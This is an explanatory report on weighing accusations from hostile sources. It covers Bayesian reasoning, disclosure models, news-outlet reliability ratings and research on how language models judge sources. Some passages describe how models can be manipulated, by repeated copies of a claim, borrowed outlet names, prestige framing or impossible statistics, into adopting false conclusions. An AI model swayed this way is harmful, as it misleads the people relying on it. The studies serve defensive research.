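The effect on a reader's overall judgment of the company is also modest. A company with one real scandal among the 20 matters has about an 80% chance of facing at least one accusation, compared with 33% for an innocent company. That makes an accusation 2.4 times as likely if the company has a scandal, so a reader who put the chance of one at 10% should raise it to about 21% after learning only that the paper "found something".

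Newspapers rarely say how many investigations came to nothing. A reader can roughly estimate the number from the campaign's length and the variety of its accusations. If one dishonest informant supplied several stories, their errors are not independent. An innocent company is then less likely to face any false accusation at all, but more likely to face several together, so several accusations with a common origin are weaker evidence than they look.

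### What silence shows

A hostile newspaper's silence about the company is also evidence. Suppose the paper would find and publish a true scandal 70% of the time and publish a false one 5% of the time. It would then stay silent in 30% of cases where the scandal was real and 95% of cases where it was not. The likelihood ratio for its silence is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, which lowers the probability of a scandal from 10% to about 3%.

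A hostile source's silence about a suspected scandal is more reassuring than a friendly source's. If a friendly trade magazine would publish only 10% of true scandals and hardly any false ones, its silence lowers a 10% probability of scandal only to about 9%. But a hostile source's silence is informative only if it looked into the matter. If there is an even chance that the hostile newspaper never investigated, its silence lowers the probability only to about 7%.

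A search engine returns only pages that exist, so a language model is unlikely to detect a missing story unless it looks for one. It would have to identify which outlets had the motive and means to report a scandal, then check whether they did.

A vague accusation can work like partial silence. The next table divides each of the paper's chances of not making the direct accusation (30% and 95%) between a vague article and no article. The reader's starting probability is again 10%.

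| What the paper prints | If managers hid a failed test | If they did not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Managers hid a failed safety test" | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| "Questions surround the company's safety tests" | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| Nothing | 15% | 65% | 3% |

With these numbers, the vague article should make the reader less suspicious, even though it sounds damaging. A hostile paper with good evidence would probably have made the direct accusation, so the weaker wording suggests that it had nothing better. The experienced listeners in the harvest example reason the same way. This inference fails if lawyers make the paper weaken true stories as often as doubtful ones.

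### When can readers infer what is missing?

Economists have studied this kind of inference with models in which a source can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. That is a reasonable simplification for an accountable source, which might face large penalties for forging a document but none for withholding one.

Suppose everyone knows that the newspaper has the results of ten battery tests, and that it may print only a true statement of the form "at least this many failed". It wants the number to look as high as possible. If it prints "at least three", a sceptical reader should conclude that exactly three failed, because with four failures the paper would have printed "at least four". If it prints nothing, the reader should conclude that none failed.

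This is the "unravelling" result, in which the source's attempts to hide good news about the company reveal it. Hagenbach and Saucet explain that readers can learn everything this way only if they are sceptical of incomplete disclosure. A trusting reader who hears "at least three" might imagine five or six.

The right amount of scepticism depends on how much evidence the source probably has. In *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, Rappoport (2025) defines exactly when one reader expects the source to have more evidence than another reader does, and shows that this is the condition for the first reader to be more sceptical after every possible message. For example, a missing document is suspicious if the newspaper has obtained the company's whole archive, but the reader can't infer much from its absence if the newspaper has only one leaked memo.

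The target's reply may reduce the need for this investigation. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated reader who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because scepticism towards one party can be enough. Competition is not generally enough for a reader who lacks that knowledge or sophistication.

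An exception arises when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a trusting reader concludes from the newspaper that six batteries failed, when the true number is three. The company then has a reason to publish the full results. If the reader instead believed the company's claim that none failed, the newspaper would have a reason to publish them. Whichever way the reader errs, one side gains by correcting the error, so the reader does not need to guess what either side is hiding.

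This works only if the side that would gain from the truth can prove it. The company may be unable to prove that nobody ever ran a secret test. Both sides can also benefit from omitting the same fact. Perhaps batteries from every manufacturer fail this test about equally often. The newspaper won't report that because it would make the company look ordinary, and the company won't mention it if it advertises its batteries as safer than the rest.

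### When an extra source reduces disclosure

Even opposing sources with good evidence may publish less when they compete. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models several biased sources, each of which may have found separate evidence. The sources can't lie, but they can pretend to have found nothing. If publishing and hiding are both free, each source publishes what it would have published alone, so a second source adds information.

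When publishing is expensive, a newspaper may keep fairly good evidence to itself, and readers then believe its accusation less than the newspaper thinks they should. A source expects other people's evidence to move readers, on average, towards its own view. So if a second source is likely to correct readers anyway, the newspaper has less reason to pay for publication, even when that source is its opponent.

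A numerical example from Kartik and colleagues can be retold with the newspaper and the battery company. The reader starts with a 50% belief that the company hid a test. Each side has an 80% chance of having evidence. That evidence is conclusive 30% of the time, and otherwise it would move the reader's belief to either 70% or 30%. Publishing costs each side as much as it would gain from moving the reader's belief 36 points in its favor.

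Suppose first that the newspaper is the only source, and that the reader expects it to publish any evidence against the company. If it says nothing, there is a one-third chance that it found nothing, which leaves belief at 50%. There is a two-thirds chance that it is hiding evidence in the company's favour, and across those cases the average belief should be 21%. The reader's belief after silence is therefore:

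(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 21%) ≈ 31%

With evidence that would move the reader to 70%, the newspaper gains about 39 points by publishing, which is worth the cost of 36.

Now suppose the company also publishes, but only when it has conclusive proof of innocence. If neither side publishes, the reader becomes slightly more suspicious, because an innocent company might have produced that proof. A newspaper whose evidence puts the chance of guilt at 70% expects that if it stays silent, the reader will put that chance at about 34% on average. Publishing now gains just under 36 points, so the newspaper keeps quiet.

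In the equilibrium with two sources, both sides publish only conclusive proof. The reader's average squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is 0.19, slightly higher than the 0.1864 in the best equilibrium with the newspaper alone. Kartik and colleagues chose the numbers to show that the effect is possible, not that it is common. They still suggest caution about the claim that adversarial procedures bring out the truth in litigation, where preparing evidence can be very expensive.

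The opposite happens when hiding evidence is expensive. A company that conceals a failed test leaves readers with too good an opinion of it. If it expects a second source to correct them, it gains less from concealment and is more likely to disclose the test itself. Extra sources then always help the reader, because they add information and make the first source more open. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury over 11 years. If the battery company faces a similar duty to report, a hostile newspaper may make it more candid.

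These results assume that the two sides find their evidence separately. If both have the same file and neither faces any cost, opposing sources each disclose less than they would alone. A reader who hears nothing from either side must consider that the company may be hiding something damaging, so silence hurts the newspaper's case less than it would if the newspaper were the only source. The same is true of the company. Some readers would then be better off hearing from only one side.

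Real sources can also exaggerate, which these models rule out. A reply is more useful if, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model, the person making it faces a penalty for lying or someone can check it. Otherwise, the reply may only add a second biased account.

### Reading the accusation beside the reply

How much a reply should change a reader's mind depends on what an innocent company would probably have said. In the earlier example, a newspaper with a likelihood ratio of 10 raised the reader's suspicion from 10% to 53%. The next table shows how four responses from the company might change that 53%. The percentages are invented, but they suit a large company with lawyers and a duty to tell investors the truth.

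| The company's response | If it hid the test | If it did not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the full laboratory records, which show a pass | 1% | 30% | 4% |
| Denies that any battery failed a test that year | 14% | 40% | 28% |
| Says that safety is its highest priority | 55% | 20% | 75% |
| Does not respond | 30% | 10% | 77% |

The records are the best reply because a guilty company would find them hard to produce. The specific denial helps less, but it still helps because the company could be punished for it if a failed test came to light. The statement about priorities doesn't address the accusation. It counts against the company almost as much as silence does, because a company that could truthfully deny the accusation usually would.

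The last two rows would be very different for a small business with no lawyer or press office. The owner might not respond in time or know which records to publish, whether or not the accusation was true, so silence would have a ratio close to 1.

Readers should also look for the company's full statement outside the article, because the newspaper chooses which sentences to print. A hostile editor may quote the remark about priorities and omit the denial. If the newspaper links to the full statement, readers can check for such omissions.

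A reply can also settle part of the dispute. Suppose the company says, "The battery that caught fire was a prototype, and we had no duty to report it." The company has admitted, against its interest, that a battery caught fire, so the reader can accept that part of the story with some confidence. The laboratory's records may show whether the battery was a prototype, and the regulator's rules may show whether the law required a report.

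Agreement between opponents is usually strong evidence, because they rarely gain from the same falsehood. But the newspaper and the company might both overstate how many homes contain the batteries, the newspaper to make the danger seem greater and the company to make the product seem popular. Before accepting a point that both sides assert, a reader should check whether it helps them both.

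## What do reliability ratings of news outlets measure?

Reliability ratings measure how closely an outlet follows accepted journalistic practice and how often someone has caught it publishing falsehoods. Some raters also give credit for signs of accountability, such as corrections and named owners. None of the three best-known raters measures how hostile an outlet is to the particular company or politician in a story. A rating can therefore help a reader estimate t and f for an accusation, but can't replace the estimate.

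### How three organisations grade an outlet

NewsGuard is an American company that sells its ratings to advertisers, researchers and AI developers. According to its *News Reliability Ratings* page, the company covers more than 35,000 sources. Its analysts are trained journalists who check each website against the nine criteria in its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. A site gets all of the points for a criterion or none.

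| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoids publishing significant falsehoods | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors openly | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors | 5 |

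If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks it for comment. At least one senior editor and NewsGuard's co-CEOs then review the result. NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

Media Bias Fact Check (MBFC), a website founded by Dave Van Zandt, scores political lean separately from factual reporting. Under Media Bias Fact Check's *Methodology*, the lean score runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. Economic and social views each make up 35% of it, and the balance of the outlet's news reports and editorials makes up the rest. The factual score runs from 0, the best, to 10, the worst:

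factual score = 0.40 × failed fact-checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Each item also has a score from 0 to 10. In MBFC's example, an outlet that scores 4 for failed fact-checks, 6 for sourcing, 7 for transparency and 6 for one-sidedness gets 5.45 overall, or "Mixed". Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and a primary editor makes the final decision.

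One-sidedness has little effect on the factual score. An outlet that scored 6 for one-sidedness and perfectly on everything else would get 0.6, which MBFC still calls "High". But political lean matters much more in MBFC's overall credibility grade. For example, a new website with few readers and a "High" factual rating gets 3 points for that rating. If it is centrist, it gets 3 more for lack of bias and reaches 6, the threshold for high credibility. If it is clearly left-wing or right-wing, it gets only 1 more, and its total of 4 means medium credibility. Someone who sees only the overall grade can't tell whether an outlet lost points for errors or for its political lean.

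Ad Fontes Media, which publishes the Media Bias Chart, rates individual articles and broadcasts and then combines the results. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues) describes panels of three analysts, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist. Each analyst gives an article a reliability score from 0 to 64 and a bias score from −42 to +42. If the three scores are within eight points, their average becomes the article's score. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article, and a second panel takes over if they still disagree.

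Ad Fontes needs at least 15 articles to rate a website fully. Its staff choose the site's most prominent articles, so the sample is not random. Articles with reliability scores below 24 count more than the rest, because Otero and colleagues consider a source highly unreliable if even 5% of its content is inaccurate or fabricated.

### Accountability and hostility in the grades

Four of NewsGuard's criteria, worth 30 points in total, concern accountability: corrections, disclosed ownership, named editors and named authors. MBFC gives transparency a quarter of the weight in its factual score and ignores errors that the outlet has corrected. Ad Fontes judges only content, so in principle an anonymous site could score as well as a newspaper that printed the same words.

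These criteria help show who is responsible for a story, but not what would happen to those people if the story were false. They don't cover whether a court could make the outlet pay, whether an insurer would pay instead, or whether the audience would care. A partisan channel with a named owner and a corrections page could earn all 30 NewsGuard points even if its viewers rewarded it for false attacks on the other side.

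NewsGuard normally expects an established site to publish at least one correction a year, so a small site that made no mistakes could lose 12.5 points on the corrections test. NewsGuard also deducts 5 points from sites whose journalists hide their names because they are in danger, and it acknowledges that this is a weakness of its system.

Sites with very different faults can get similar total scores. Suppose one site prints nothing false but hides its owner, editors and authors and never publishes a correction. If it passes NewsGuard's other criteria, it scores 70. Another site is fully transparent and fails only the criteria for falsehoods and responsible reporting, so it scores 60. Both scores fall in the "Credible with Exceptions" band, although in practice the second site would probably fail on corrections too and drop out of that band.

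The ratings contain less information about hostility. MBFC and Ad Fontes place outlets on a scale from left to right, but a newspaper that campaigns against a battery company might be centrist on everything else. NewsGuard comes closer to measuring hostility, because it expects outlets to disclose conflicts of interest and any point of view their news coverage promotes. But a newspaper that declares its campaign can pass those tests and score 100. Readers who know about the campaign can allow for it, but they won't learn about it from the score.

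### Grading sources and claims separately

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. They rate most of these as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and they discourage almost any use of "deprecated" sources such as the *Daily Mail*. One outlet can have several entries. Fox News, for example, has been rated lower for politics and science than for other news.

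Wikipedia's guideline on sources also says that a reliable source does not have to be neutral, unbiased or objective. Wikipedia's articles must be neutral, but editors can use biased sources to write them, and the guideline suggests that they consider naming such a source in the text. An editor could therefore cite the hostile newspaper for the failed battery test if the article made clear who made the accusation.

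Intelligence services grade each piece of information as well as its source. Under the Admiralty code, which NATO members use, a letter from A to E rates the source's reliability, from best to worst, and F means the analyst has too little history to judge. A number from 1 to 5 rates the information, from confirmed to improbable, and 6 means the analyst can't assess it. An analyst might grade the newspaper's accusation B6 on the day it appears, then B1 after the regulator publishes a record of the failed test.

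Analysts should grade the source (the letter) and the report (the number) independently, so that a source's good reputation does not make an unchecked report look confirmed. They seem to find this difficult. US Army researchers examined graded reports from a field exercise in the 1960s and found that the letter and number usually matched, as in B2 or C3. Some matching is natural because reliable sources tend to supply accurate information, but if the two grades nearly always match, the second adds little information.

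The Admiralty code has no separate mark for hostility either. It rates a newspaper's reliability with one letter, whether the paper is reporting on the battery company or the football club next door.

### Do the raters agree?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. Three came from NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes. The others were ratings of 60 sites by eight professional fact-checkers, an academic compilation of earlier lists, and the Iffy index of unreliable sources. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is the maximum. After estimating the missing ratings statistically, Lin and colleagues found that a single underlying score explained 68% of the variation in the ratings.

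Raters' scores are more likely to correlate highly when a list includes both excellent and terrible sites. Raters can agree that Reuters is better than Infowars and still disagree about the outlets in between, many of which are partisan. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the left-wing site Common Dreams scored 0.75 with MBFC, 0.60 with Ad Fontes and 0.03 with the fact-checkers.

The choice of rater also affects how many sites look unreliable. Many researchers follow NewsGuard in treating a score below 60 out of 100 as a failure. When Lin and colleagues put all the ratings on the same scale, 80% of the sites rated by the fact-checkers scored below 60, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. The fact-checkers and Ad Fontes had rated different selections of sites, so the gap doesn't prove that the fact-checkers were stricter.

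Some of the agreement comes from overlap between the raters. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias Fact Check (MBFC) graded low for credibility, so agreement between the two on those sites is almost guaranteed. MBFC's *Ad Fontes Media* page compares the Media Bias Chart with MBFC's grades and calls the two broadly similar. NewsGuard gives MBFC 100 out of 100, according to PIEGraph's *Methods and Data*, which describes a research tool that uses MBFC's ratings. The raters therefore know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between independent raters.

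Raters who had never seen one another's grades could still make the same mistake. If they all took a calm tone as a sign of accuracy, they would all overrate calm outlets. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings would not remove a bias shared by all the raters. A better test would be to check a random sample of factual claims from each outlet and compare the results with the grades.

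### From a grade to a single accusation

A grade for a whole outlet treats all its stories as equally good. Lin and colleagues accept that this is rarely true, noting that poor websites often reprint accurate articles from agencies such as the Associated Press. An article on Poynter (2023) gives an example from Ad Fontes's bias ratings. Some episodes of the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* lean strongly left and others strongly right, so its average is near the centre, slightly closer than that of the *Wall Street Journal*, which Ad Fontes rates as far more reliable.

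There is also a mathematical reason not to apply an outlet's accuracy to one of its accusations. Raters judge how much of an outlet's published work is false, whereas f is the chance that it would publish a given false claim. Suppose a newspaper prints every true story that reaches it and 20% of the false ones, whatever the subject. Its likelihood ratio is then always 5, but its accuracy depends on what share of the stories that reach it are true.

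| Stories that reach the newspaper | True | False | Printed | Share of printed stories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 routine reports | 950 | 50 | 960 | 99% |
| 1,000 accusations of hidden wrongdoing | 100 | 900 | 280 | 36% |

If most of the newspaper's output is routine, raters will find it very accurate. A reader who assumed its accusations were equally accurate would believe far too many of them.

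A rating can also make an outlet's accusations seem less trustworthy than they are. Suppose an investigative website receives the same 1,000 accusations and prints every true one but only 5% of the false ones. About 69% of its stories will be true, so it will rate below a newspaper that mostly prints routine reports. Yet its accusations deserve much more trust than the newspaper's, because its likelihood ratio is 20, meaning that it is 20 times as likely to print a true accusation as a false one.

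Hostility makes a general grade even less useful, because the newspaper's f may be higher for the company it wants to close than for anyone else. A reviewer who reads five or even 15 stories may not see one about that company. MBFC's record of failed fact-checks covers five years, but it is a count rather than a rate, so ten failures give an outlet the worst possible score on that item whether it published a thousand stories or a million. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, so a prominent outlet may accumulate failures faster than an obscure one that is less accurate.

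### The charge of political bias

Conservatives have accused NewsGuard of favouring liberal outlets. Vazquez (2023) reported in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The article appeared on NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media. Sibarium (2026) objected in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources and licenses its data to AI companies.

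The 25-point gap could come from analysts' bias, a real difference in accuracy, or the choice of outlets to compare, and the average alone can't show which. A more informative test would give analysts articles with the outlet's name removed and the political sides reversed, then check whether their judgements changed.

The criticism about Chinese media fits a weakness in the method. A state outlet can earn points for naming its owner, editors and authors, even if its government would punish it for accurate reporting but not for false reporting. NewsGuard partly accounts for this, because a government-owned outlet can fail the criterion on falsehoods for uncritically repeating its government's false claims, even if it quotes them correctly.

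NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, and that there is no "liberal" or "conservative" way to publish corrections. This is a good answer for corrections, but it is less convincing for the criteria on falsehoods and responsible reporting, which are worth 40 points and require analysts to decide what counts as egregiously misleading. Ad Fontes Media acknowledges on its *Methodology* page that its chart is biased ("Yes it is!"), but says its politically mixed panels limit the problem. Mixing the panels can balance members' party loyalties, but it can't correct a mistake that all three members make. MBFC also accepts that its ratings are human judgements and does not claim that they are perfectly objective.

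The argument has also involved the US government. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, demanded documents from NewsGuard. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers had colluded in politically motivated boycotts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agency accused NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech.

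NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, claiming that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. NewsGuard also says that the conservative channel Newsmax instigated the government's campaign. The FTC rejected the retaliation argument when NewsGuard petitioned against the demand.

The FTC closed the investigation in April 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that three large advertising agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had settled a separate case by agreeing not to collude in using NewsGuard or other ratings to control where they bought advertising. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, one of its lawyers told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The judge left NewsGuard free to ask again, and it appealed immediately.

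This dispute is poor evidence of whether the ratings are accurate or biased. The judge based the decision on harm to NewsGuard, and the settlement concerned collusion between advertisers. Advertisers could use accurate ratings to collude, and a biased rating system could still have First Amendment protection.

### Do language models reproduce the ratings?

Language models can grade news outlets from memory, and their grades partly match those of experts. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1 for each. The latest version of the paper covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On the 3,077 sites that every model agreed to rate, the models' scores correlated at 0.50 on average with the combined expert ratings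 from Lin and colleagues.

The models' ratings agreed much more closely with one another (average correlation 0.79). The models may have been trained on much of the same text, so a second model's agreement is not independent confirmation of the first model's grade. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often gave no rating when they had too little information about a site, while smaller ones tended to make more errors. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, aldf.com, with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, aldf.org.

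Yang and Menczer also found that the models favoured liberal outlets relative to the expert ratings, on 2,683 sites whose audiences' political leaning they could identify. Someone who thinks the experts already favour liberal outlets should conclude that the models do so even more. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican made it favour outlets on that side.

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 the text of 2,302 homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They were less accurate with sites that NewsGuard rates reliable, and GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of those unreliable. All three models made this error more often with right-leaning sites.

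Sites in the middle again caused the most disagreement. The models matched MBFC on more than 90% of the sites it rated high or low in credibility. Of the sites it rated medium, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them almost equally between reliable and unreliable. A campaigning newspaper with a decent factual record could easily fall into this medium group, since MBFC's credibility formula deducts points for bias.

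Loru and colleagues asked the models which words on each homepage had mattered most to their answers. For unreliable sites, the models often listed "Trump", "deep state" and "natural cures". For reliable ones, GPT-4o mini and Llama often listed "local news". These lists are the models' own explanations and may not describe how they actually reached their answers. If the lists are roughly right, the models judged sites largely by subject and tone, and could give an accurate outlet a lower rating for covering subjects they associate with unreliable sites.

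The published version of the paper, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compared six models with experts and ordinary people. It concluded that models may rely on associations between words where an expert would apply criteria. That would be a particular problem when judging accountability, because a homepage's wording reveals little about whether an outlet corrects its errors or could afford to lose a libel suit.

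*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, a later study by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, collected ratings of 47 outlets from three other models, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared these ratings with expert grades and with surveys of people from different political camps. The surveys can show whether a model's rating of an outlet matches one camp's view when it differs from the experts' grade.

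*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied eight outlets and found that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, have learned expectations about how credible each news brand is. These expectations affect the models' judgements, and the paper warns that people could exploit them to make content look more or less credible than it is. Even without such manipulation, a model that trusts a famous newspaper because of its name may trust it just as much when the newspaper is writing about a company it wants to close.

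## Do language models take account of who is speaking and why?

Language models take some account of who is speaking and why, but unevenly. They tend to favour government agencies and newspapers over individuals. In short invented scenarios, they discount advice from people who profit by giving it, but they mostly fail to do so with real advertisements. They can also prefer a weak source's claim over a stronger source's simply because it appears twice. No published experiment seems to have tested whether models believe a hostile source more when it would be penalised for a false claim.

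### Government, newspapers and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 language models 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims. For instance, two tables might list different cities for a company's headquarters. The companies, people and buildings were fictional, so the right answers could not have been in the models' training data. The sources, also fictional, were government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts and private people.

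To measure the effect of a source, they compared a model's answers with and without it:

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | the same tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 75% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media account, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer based on its position.

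Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and every model favoured a fact with a named source over one without. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A private person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

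A model's answer about which source is more credible imperfectly predicts its behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences were in the same direction as their behaviour but stronger. In another 38, they were in the opposite direction. The grades that models give news outlets on request may therefore differ from the weight they give those outlets when answering a question.

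All 13 models are now old. They belong to the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Saying it twice

Repetition could reverse the order. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

- Two users each had their own copy of the same table. Preferences moved by an average of 34 points, and every model now favoured the users' answer over the agency's.
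- One user's table appeared twice. Preferences moved by 30 points, and again every model favoured the repeated answer.
- Two users' names appeared above a single table. Preferences moved by only 6 points, and the models kept to the agency's answer.

This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence justifies, because only a second user could have checked the fact independently. If a search returned the newspaper's battery story and copies of it from several other sites, models like these could count the copies as support.

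Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one of the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B. When a table appeared twice, they trained it to give the same answer probabilities that the original model gave when the table appeared once. The sources in the training examples were newspapers and private individuals, and those in the test examples were government agencies and social media accounts.

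The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source conflicted with an unattributed claim. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The method teaches a model to disregard a second copy of a claim, but not to recognise when a second report rests on separate evidence.

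Some newer models can tell a separate observation from a repeated one when the text spells out where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented disputes between sources. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, and adding a second messenger who passed on the same observation changed them by about 6. When the second messenger had a separate observation instead, the choices changed by a further 59 points. This further change was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol.

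### The same words under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but the names of different real outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, Phi-4 and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

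This kind of preference can be reasonable, because some outlets print fewer falsehoods than others. But the model should give an outlet's name roughly the right weight and be able to ignore it when asked.

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from the left, centre and right. Each model chose one of three articles about an event. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, largely because of the outlets' names. When the experimenters put left-leaning or centrist names on right-leaning articles, the models chose those articles more often.

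Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions worked better when they gave a model something to look for. In a separate shopping task, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. By analogy, "check whether the paper has a campaign against this company" might work better than "ignore the paper's reputation", though the study did not test this.

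Some of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose a paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Their use of credentials was less consistent. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but ones with more followers when choosing between articles. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding date.

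Models must also recognise an outlet under its different names. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models generally matched an outlet's web address and accounts to its brand when the spelling was similar. Khan and colleagues warn that this could help impostors. Someone who registered an address resembling a newspaper's could borrow its reputation without its legal liability, so the newspaper's accountability would be no reason to believe the impostor's claims.

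### Fame, prestige and track record

Models seem to rely more on an outlet's fame than on its accuracy, which is harder to notice. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a particular country and year. They then told each model that a real news outlet had given a different figure and asked again.

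A model that used reliability well would move its answer further towards a figure when the figure came from a more reliable outlet. The models were near chance at this. Popularity affected them about twice as much as reliability, although neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards figures that were closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets. One of the simple prompts that helped was asking a model to rate the outlet's reliability before it answered. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

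Zhang and colleagues included a late-2026 model, GPT-6 Sol, in their tests and gave the models explicit track records for two sources that disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the records and measured how often this changed a model's choice.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
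|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the answer from the source with the better record is seven times as likely to be right as the other, and a reader should always choose it. Zhang and colleagues do not treat any choice as correct, because other features of a scenario may matter. Still, the table shows that a model can identify which source has the better record and make almost no use of that information.

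Prompting changed this for two Qwen models. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26 points. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. Prompting had little effect on a smaller Qwen model.

Prestige can also make false claims more persuasive. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studied AI agents that search for documents and write reports. The agents adopted false conclusions 61% of the time when the misleading source had high authority and 46% when it had low authority. Format mattered more, with a rate of 61% for text laid out like a research paper and 38% for a social media post. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the supposed source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. When the claims were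 worded in absolute terms, prestige had the opposite effect.

A source can gain influence even from statistics that cannot be right. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) placed an analyst's estimate alongside three others in a workplace chat. In one version, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and put customer retention between 74.97% and 75.03%. A correct margin of error for that sample would be more than 50 times as wide. The six models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, nearly always spotted the problem when they reviewed this claim alone. But in the chats, impossible statistics like these added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. A hostile source could gain influence in the same way by presenting its claims in statistical language.

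### Why is the speaker saying this?

Psychologists use the term motivational vigilance for adjusting one's belief in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with people and with a mathematical model of how a rational listener would do this. In the mathematical model, the speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

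joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A speaker is more likely to recommend a product if the joint reward from the listener following the advice is high. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer from the recommendation how good the product probably is.

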